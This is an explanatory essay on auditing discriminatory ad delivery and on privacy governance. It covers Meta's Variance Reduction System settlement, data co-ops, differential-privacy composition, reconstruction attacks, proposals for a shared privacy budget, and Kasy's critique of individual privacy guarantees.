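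The expected share of "shown" reports is 0.10 × 0.731 + 0.90 × 0.269, or 31.5 per cent, among the white users and 30.6 per cent among the Black users. The gap in the reports is 0.9 percentage points instead of 2, so it is much harder to distinguish from random variation. Detecting it takes about 39,000 people per group.

That figure assumes the auditor knows which group each person belongs to. If the phone also randomises the user's race at ε = 1, and the groups are equal in size, the auditor needs about 184,000 people per group. Each person's total privacy loss also doubles, and it would grow further with each additional ad the auditor asked about.

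Secure multiparty computation can mostly avoid this problem. It lets several organisations calculate a result together without any of them seeing the data behind it. For example, to report the number 1, a phone that displayed the ad sends a random number, say 417,203, to one server and 582,798 to another, so that the two add up to 1,000,001. Each server adds up the numbers it receives from all the phones. The servers then combine their totals and discard the whole millions, which leaves the number of people who saw the ad. Neither server can work out an individual answer unless they collude.

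The servers can also add noise to the count before anyone sees it. At ε = 1 the noise changes each count by only about one person on average, so 3,200 people per group are again roughly enough. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues recommend both techniques, but the choice between them matters more than they suggest in their brief discussion, because local differential privacy requires far more volunteers, while secure multiparty computation depends on volunteers trusting the servers' operators not to collude.

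### Oversight by a regulator

The authors consider giving the collective perspective to a government agency, to approved researchers and journalists, or to a data co-op. An agency could act on what it found. In 2019, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission found that seven employers had broken the law by excluding women or older workers from job ads on Facebook. But an agency's priorities change with the government. In April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, which concern practices that disadvantage a group whether or not anyone intended it. Skewed ad delivery often falls into this category.

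Meta's 2022 settlement with the US government is the best available test of continuous oversight. According to the Justice Department, Meta agreed to stop using its "Special Ad Audience" tool for housing ads and to pay $115,054, then the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act. An earlier audit had found that the tool, which worked much like lookalike audiences, was also demographically biased. Meta also had to build the Variance Reduction System, which evens out the delivery of housing ads by sex and estimated race. When the two sides agreed on targets for the system, the Justice Department said court oversight would run until 27 June 2026.

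The system compares the people who could have seen an ad with the people who did. "Impressions" are the number of times Meta displays an ad. A group's eligible share is its share of all the ad impressions that the target audience received in the previous thirty days, and its delivered share is its share of the impressions for this particular ad. The settlement defines variance as

variance = ½ × sum over groups of |eligible share − delivered share|

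If men and women each have an eligible share of 50 per cent, but men receive 40 per cent of the impressions and women 60 per cent, the variance is 10 per cent. The system then raises or lowers the advertiser's bids for particular users to bring each group's share of impressions closer to its eligible share. Meta had to keep variance to 10 per cent or less by sex for 91.7 per cent of housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions, and by estimated race for 81 per cent of them.

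Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside by running 36 pairs of identical ads, each for 24 hours with a budget of $20. They labelled one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which switched the system on. The ads were for things like a hair product, golf and university courses, because Meta might have rejected a real housing ad without the label. In all 18 pairs that tested race, variance was above 10 per cent without the system and below 10 per cent with it. Their baseline was the average of the ads with the system switched on, which makes those ads' variance look smaller. But that average was 42 per cent Black, close to a separate estimate of 43 per cent for the users Meta had matched to their lists.

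The system therefore seems to do what the settlement required. But the labelled ads reached 9.8 per cent fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching a thousand people rose by 12 per cent. When the researchers instead divided the same $20 equally among white men, white women, Black men and Black women, they usually reached more people in every group than Meta's system did. Meta's design therefore caused the loss of reach, which was not a necessary consequence of fairness.

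Part of the problem is that the settlement's targets count impressions instead of people, so an ad shown once each to a hundred men and a hundred times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced. The targets also give small and large ads equal weight. Imana and colleagues calculated that, in a sample of political ads, exempting the largest 19 per cent would exempt 79 per cent of impressions. They showed that the settlement allowed Meta to do this with housing ads, not that Meta had done it.

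Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, apparently in a weaker form. When the researchers labelled the hair-product ad as housing, 43 to 44 per cent of its audience was Black. The share was 55 to 60 per cent when they labelled it as a job or credit ad, and 60 to 65 per cent when they gave it no label. This was one ad tested on three audiences, so the result needs repeating. Upturn's *Evaluating Meta's Variance Reduction System* (2025) adds that the system ignores disability, national origin and combinations of traits, such as being Black and a woman.

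The settlement gave an outside reviewer data on both vectors, but not independent access to them. The reviewer was Guidehouse, a consultancy that Meta proposed and paid. It received totals from Meta every four months and checked the arithmetic, but it could not inspect Meta's internal data and did not run test ads. Meta also added noise for differential privacy without telling the reviewer the value of ε. If a test had disagreed with Meta's figures, Meta could have blamed the noise. Imana and colleagues recommend that future settlements require proof that a company has applied differential privacy correctly. At the very least, the company should disclose ε, since an auditor who doesn't know how much noise to expect can't tell whether a discrepancy comes from the noise or from an error.

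Race is a further difficulty because Meta does not ask users for it. Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes, and assigns a person to a group when the estimated probability passes 50 per cent. Mistakes in these labels tend to shrink the measured gap between groups, much as randomised response does. An auditor can correct exactly for randomised response because its error rate is known, but the error rate of Meta's race estimates is much less certain.

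### Access for vetted researchers

Researchers can look for harms that no agency has thought to investigate, including harms that are still legal. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request non-public data from the largest platforms to study "systemic risks", which include discrimination. The detailed rules took effect in October 2025. Applicants must show that they are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure, and a national regulator decides whether to pass their request to the platform.

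This is more promising than the ad repository, because a researcher could ask for the link between users' traits and the ads they saw. It still doesn't provide a collective perspective. Each request covers a particular project, so nobody has to keep monitoring the platform after the project ends. Platforms also can't provide ethnicity data they don't have. Companies may resist even the weaker duties. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for the failings of its ad repository and for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

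### Data co-ops

The Data Co-Op Lab's five principal researchers are Ligett, Nissim, Alexandra Wood, the philosopher Elizabeth Edenberg and the cryptographer Benny Pinkas. The Lab proposes to put co-ops between users and platforms and to study which combination of technology, economic tools and policy would make them work. So far it seems to have contributed to workshops and papers. Its website describes a research plan but lists no working co-op, pilot or software.

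According to the Federmann Cyber Security Research Center's summary of the 2019 Jerusalem workshop, a co-op's members would decide together what data to share and for whose benefit. At the workshop, Gal Yona of the Weizmann Institute suggested that a co-op could also audit how fairly services treated its members.

Co-operatives are common in farming, retail and finance, but few people have joined one for their data. Nicole (2025), in *From Theory to Action*, reports that 16 experts interviewed in late 2024 considered data co-ops very promising but rare and often small. Mendonça, Di Marzo and Abdennadher (2025), in *Data Cooperatives*, name coordination, growth and keeping members engaged as the main problems. At the Jerusalem workshop, the philosopher Michele Loi warned that a co-op creates little economic value until it has a critical mass of members, and that when members hold back some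 of their data, the remaining data is less representative.

A small co-op would also have little bargaining power, because of the same collective nature of data that undermines individual consent. If 2 per cent of users threaten to withdraw their data, a platform can still learn most of what it wants from similar people among the other 98 per cent. Only a very large co-op, or one whose members were unusually hard to replace, could use such a threat effectively.

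Co-ops also depend on rights held by individuals. Nicolo Zingales, a legal scholar, told the workshop that European law lets people move their data to an intermediary and lets non-profit bodies bring complaints on their behalf. But the right to move data covers what people provided, and may not cover what a platform inferred from it. A platform can also refuse a transfer that would affect other people's rights, which is a serious limit because much social media data concerns more than one person.

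Ligett and Nissim could reply that they never proposed relying on co-ops alone, since the Lab's plan includes policy changes. A co-op also needs millions of members to have bargaining power over Facebook, but for an audit, a few thousand from each group could be enough to detect whether Facebook shows a housing ad unevenly. People who join data co-ops are probably not typical users, so the co-op would probably have to correct for the differences.

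The EU's Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, already regulates data co-operatives as a type of data intermediary. Intermediaries must stay neutral, may not exploit the data for their own purposes, and must act in the best interests of the individuals they serve. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving these rules into another law, the Data Act, and making registration voluntary. That might make a co-op cheaper to start, but neither the current rules nor the proposal requires platforms to supply the data an audit needs. A co-op would still have to rely on its members' individual rights, or ask them to install software that records the ads they see.

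## Privacy loss when the same data are used many times

An auditor who asks the same volunteers about a hundred ads learns more about each volunteer than one who asks about a single ad. Repeated analysis of hospital records, census returns and other data that many people want to use likewise reveals more about the people in them. Ligett and her co-authors conclude that the law should treat each use of such data as using up something scarce, although economists don't usually think of data that way.

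### Which good is rival

Jones and Tonetti's *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (2020) starts from the observation that data are non-rival, meaning that any number of firms can use the same medical records at once, whereas two people can't burn the same barrel of oil. *Consumers should own their data*, their summary for general readers, gives the example of software that reads medical scans, which will diagnose better if it is trained on scans from every hospital in a country than if it is trained on one hospital's.

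In a 2019 working paper, Jones and Tonetti estimate what society loses when firms don't share data. In their main numerical example, firms that own data sell only 13 per cent of it to other firms, because they fear competitors will use it to replace them. Consumers who own their data sell 49 per cent, close to the ideal of 56 per cent. Welfare is 93 per cent of the best possible level when firms own the data, over 99 per cent when consumers do, and about 40 per cent when the government bans data sales. Jones and Tonetti warn that the example is not calibrated to the US economy and that their way of modelling privacy is ad hoc.

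In that example, well-being depends on

log(consumption) − (κ/2) × (share of data that other firms use)²

where κ, set at 0.2, measures how much people mind the sharing. If firms share everything, consumers lose as much as they would from a 10 per cent cut in consumption. The cost depends on how much of the data firms share. It does not rise with the number of analyses they run on it.

In *On the Rival Nature of Data* (2025), Gordon-Tapiero, Ligett and Nissim challenge the view that data are non-rival. Their title describes data as rival, but the follow-up they wrote with Muhammad Saad of Georgetown University, *On the Rival Nature of Data Use in the Context of Privacy*, is more precise. It distinguishes data, the encoded information in a file, from data use, the release of information drawn from that file. The file may be rival or non-rival, depending on the case, but the four authors hold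 that its use is always rival where privacy matters, because each informative answer reveals something about the people in the file.

"Rival" is a slightly odd word for this, because analyzing a file doesn't use it up, and a second firm's analysis can be just as accurate as the first's. If nobody limits the total privacy loss, the extra loss falls on the people in the file, which economists would call an externality, like pollution. Once a regulator sets a limit, firms compete for what remains of it, much as factories compete for permits under a cap on emissions. The claim is therefore compatible with Jones and Tonetti's claim about files, but it implies that the privacy loss they describe should grow with use.

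### Reconstructing a file from its statistics

Two statistics that are harmless separately can together reveal private information about someone. Suppose a company reports in March that 31 of its 212 employees have claimed for mental health treatment, and its insurer reports in April that 30 of 211 have. Anyone who knows that only Bob left in between can tell from the two reports that he had claimed.

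In 2003 Irit Dinur and Nissim proved a much more general result. Suppose a file records whether each of n people has some medical condition. An attacker can ask how many people in any chosen group have it, and every answer is wrong by at most E. The attacker lists every possible version of the file and discards any that would make an answer wrong by more than E.

The true file always passes this test. Suppose a false version passes too, and k people have the condition in reality but not in that version. For that group, the true count is k and the false version's count is zero. The answer was within E of both numbers, so k is at most 2E. The same argument applies to people who have the condition only in the false version, so any version that passes is wrong about at most 4E people. With 1,000 people and errors of up to 10, the attacker gets at least 960 of them right.

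Nobody could ask about every possible group of people in a file of 1,000, but Dinur and Nissim also showed that a manageable number of randomly chosen questions is enough to reconstruct nearly all of the file. This works if the errors are well below the square root of the number of people in the file, which is about 32 here. To prevent reconstruction, whoever holds the file must give fewer answers or less accurate ones. Abowd and Schmutte (2018), in *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices*, write that the theorem "sounded the death knell" for the methods statistical agencies typically used.

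### How values of ε add up

Differential privacy, which limits how much one person's record can change the probability of any result, makes it possible to keep count of the loss. Suppose two releases use the same records, each with its own fresh random noise. Changing Bob's record can multiply the probability of the first result by at most e^ε₁ and that of the second by at most e^ε₂. It can therefore multiply the probability of seeing both results by at most

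e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁ + ε₂)

The values of ε add up, and computer scientists call the largest total they will allow the "privacy budget". *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025) describes two cases in which the total grows more slowly. If releases draw on separate groups of people, the total is the largest single ε. Further calculations on a result that already meets the condition add nothing to the total.

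Suppose an observer knows every record in a file except Bob's, and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that Bob has diabetes. Those are odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. After any set of releases,

new odds ≤ e^(total ε) × old odds

One release at ε = 0.1 can multiply the odds by at most 1.105, which would raise a probability of 10 per cent to about 10.9 per cent. Twenty such releases have a total ε of 2 and can multiply the odds by at most 7.39, which would raise the same probability to about 45 per cent. Fifty releases could raise it to at most about 94 per cent.

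These are worst cases, and simple addition is too pessimistic for a large number of small releases. A thousand releases at ε = 0.01 add up to 10. If a regulator accepts roughly a one-in-a-million chance that the guarantee will fail, the total under a tighter theorem is about 1.8. A regulator that relied on simple addition would reject a lot of harmless research.

### The proposal for a shared budget

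Gordon-Tapiero, Saad, Ligett and Nissim presented this argument at a conference on privacy and public policy at Georgetown in February 2026. Their abstract and their slides, *Navigating the Data Use & Privacy Tradeoff* (2026), discuss data protection rules in the European Union and the United States without naming any statute. The researchers credit American regulation with recognising the "mosaic effect", in which separate releases are harmless alone but revealing together. But the rules still assess each dataset separately, at the time of release. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues find that even frameworks that recognise accumulating harm mostly emphasise individual control.

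The GDPR generally stops organisations from reusing personal data for a new, incompatible purpose, but it treats scientific research and statistics as compatible if there are suitable safeguards. That rule is sensible for a single study, but it doesn't require anyone to count how many studies use the same data. Individual control doesn't help much either, because Alice might agree to twenty studies in turn, each with a small ε, without anyone telling her the total privacy loss.

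Gordon-Tapiero and three co-authors want regulators to count disclosure risk across uses, parties, sources and time. They propose appointing data curators to track a shared privacy budget, divide it among users and enforce the limits. They also want less data use overall, with priority for analyses that cause little privacy loss. They recommend synthetic data, which are artificial records that imitate the statistical patterns of the real ones. If the method that generates the records is differentially private, anyone can reuse them without further privacy loss.

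A regulator would first have to decide whether the budget covers one file or everything that organisations hold about a person, and whether it lasts a year or a lifetime. The regulator would then need a register of releases, the power to refuse new ones, and a way to check that companies had added the noise they reported. According to *DPolicy* (2025), current practice makes little use of differential privacy's ability to assess cumulative risk, so few organisations could supply such a register today.

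Most existing releases would not fit into the register anyway. An exact statistic about people's records has no finite ε, because changing one record can make a possible result impossible. A single exact average would exceed any budget. The regulator would have to either require noise in every release it counted or judge exact releases by some rougher measure.

The budget also limits only what people learn from the releases. A shared budget could restrict what Facebook publishes or sells to others, but Facebook already has its users' raw records and could still use them to choose someone's ads without going through a noisy interface.

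### Setting the limit and dividing it

Differential privacy doesn't determine how much total privacy loss a regulator should allow. Abowd and Schmutte treat this as an ordinary economic choice, in which an agency should add noise until a little more privacy is worth no more to society than the accuracy lost. They describe the protection as a non-rival public good, because one guarantee covers everyone in the file. This is consistent with the claim that use is rival, since researchers compete for shares of the privacy budget while Alice and Bob both benefit from the limit.

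The rule is hard to apply because, as Abowd and Schmutte admit, economists know too little about how much people would pay for privacy or for accurate statistics. Agencies may choose a very large ε. The US Census Bureau set a total ε of 19.61 for the 2020 census data that states use to redraw electoral districts. By the formula above, an observer's odds could rise by a factor of more than 300 million. The limit therefore guarantees almost no protection, though the bureau's noise probably protects people much better than this worst case suggests.

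*Your bids are showing* (2026) measures the same trade-off for companies instead of people, using the bids that power plants submit to electricity markets. At ε = 2, an attacker trying to recover the hidden information did barely better than chance, with a correlation of 0.02, but the published supply curve was off by 44 per cent, which would make it useless for many purposes. Increasing ε helped legitimate users more than the attacker until it reached 10, after which further increases helped the attacker more.

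The period a privacy budget covers can matter more than the value of ε. The same study finds that an ε of 4 per day gives little protection over a year, since the daily budgets add up to 1,460 over 365 days. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) describes a system with an advertised ε of 1 that allowed 16 a day, so within days the total was too high to guarantee much privacy.

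Someone also has to divide the privacy budget before knowing what people will want to ask. *But Can You Use It?* (2024) points out that some questions may then get more than they need while important ones get too little. Once the budget is gone, other researchers may be unable to reproduce earlier results. If the curator serves whoever comes first, a marketing firm could use up the budget before an epidemiologist has thought of a question. The curator could reserve some of the budget for replication and emergencies, but that would give an official who may be trained mainly in statistics a lot of power to decide which research matters.

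Firms that don't coordinate make this harder. If ten firms each have their own budget of ε = 1 for the same people, those people face a total ε of 10. If the firms share one budget, any of them can exhaust it and lock out its competitors. *Big Bird* (2025) addresses this problem for websites that measure advertising through a user's browser. It keeps a shared budget but limits how much an attacker can use based on how many real user actions, such as clicks, the attacker can attract.

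A browser can do this because it runs on the user's own device and handles every request. When a hospital, a bank and a data broker all hold records on Bob, no one can monitor every request across all three. To count his total loss, a regulator would need to know which files he appears in, and a list of those files would itself be sensitive, particularly if one of them belonged to an addiction clinic. The regulator could avoid the list by assuming that everyone appears in every file, but it would then have to ration use of the data much more tightly.

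Another option is to charge for privacy loss instead of capping it. *A Theory of Pricing Private Data* (2012) proposes a market in which buyers choose how accurate an answer they want and pay the people who lose privacy as a result. The market maker must make sure that the price compensates everyone in the data, but no longer has to enforce a privacy budget. But a rich enough buyer could purchase nearly exact answers, and people outside the data would get nothing for what the answers revealed about them.

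### How much reuse a budget would prevent

A budget that blocked most reuse would lose the gains that Jones and Tonetti describe. Tonetti told the American Economic Association (2020) that a law forbidding firms to sell or share data protects privacy "in a really costly way". How much a budget reduces the data's usefulness depends heavily on how many people are in the file. Suppose a curator divides a total ε of 1 equally among 1,000 head counts. Each count then has an ε of 0.001 and is off by about 1,000 people on average. An error of that size hardly matters in a country of 50 million, but it makes the counts worthless for a town of 5,000 or a rare disease with 5,000 patients nationwide.

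If a published table or diagnostic model was produced with differential privacy, a thousand hospitals can use it without any further privacy loss. Synthetic data extend this to some questions the curator didn't foresee. But Dinur and Nissim's theorem applies to synthetic files too, so no such file can be both private and accurate on every question. A file built to preserve the link between age and income, for example, may give unreliable answers about a rare drug reaction.

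For large populations and common questions, then, a budget need not rule out much of what Jones and Tonetti want. Small groups would lose more, and researchers often know the least about them. Jones and Tonetti's skin cancer example may also be harder to fit within a budget than a head count, because training software on images usually takes many passes through the same records, and each pass uses some of the budget.

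### What a privacy budget leaves untouched

Even a strict privacy budget lets an analyst learn about groups and apply what they learn to an individual. In *Individual property rights or collective democratic governance?*, the economist Maximilian Kasy argues that this can make differential privacy harmful. He imagines employers who want to avoid hiring people who will have children or elderly relatives to look after. Job-seekers would rather not reveal such plans, but they all answer a differentially private survey because each is assured that answering will have almost no consequences for them personally.

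The employers then use the survey to learn how care responsibilities (Y) depend on things they can see on an application (X), such as age and work history. In the simplest case they estimate the coefficients β in

predicted Y = X · β

and apply them to each new applicant. In a large survey the noise hardly interferes. If X predicts Y well, the employers can work out most applicants' plans, including those of people who never answered. The job-seekers would have been better off if they had all refused, but none of them had a reason to refuse alone. Kasy compares differential privacy here to a subsidy for carbon emissions, since it encourages each person to add to a collective harm.

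The comparison works only if people would otherwise have withheld their data, and in this example they might have shared it anyway. An applicant with no plans for children gains by telling the employer so, and once enough applicants do this, the employer can infer the plans of those who say nothing. Many platforms also collect data that nobody volunteered. Still, Kasy is right that a guarantee to each individual doesn't protect the group. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* makes the related point that no choice of ε can make an analysis both accurate and private if its whole purpose is to learn the private fact.

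*Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025) finds the same limitation in proposals for measuring ads privately. Those proposals don't distinguish between campaigns that use gender to target clothing ads and those that use it to target job ads, although the law treats them very differently.

Ligett had taken a broader version of this position in a talk at Princeton in September 2022. Princeton's abstract for the talk lists subversion of autonomy, discrimination and loss of trust in institutions alongside violations of privacy. In this joint work, Ligett, Gordon-Tapiero and Alexandra Wood argue that tools for controlling data and protecting privacy are "inherently insufficient" for the full range of these harms. The later proposal for a shared budget is consistent with this view. It would protect Bob's record from too many questions, but an employer could still reject him because of what other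 people's records revealed.

Kasy would address this by giving the people in the data collective control over what organisations collect, which patterns they look for and what they do with the results. One way to do this is through a citizens' council, a small group of randomly chosen people who are given pay, time and access to experts, and whose decisions bind whoever runs the algorithm. The council could allow a city to use the survey to plan nurseries but forbid employers from using it to screen applicants, even though both uses rely on the same coefficients. It would also need a way to check whether employers complied.
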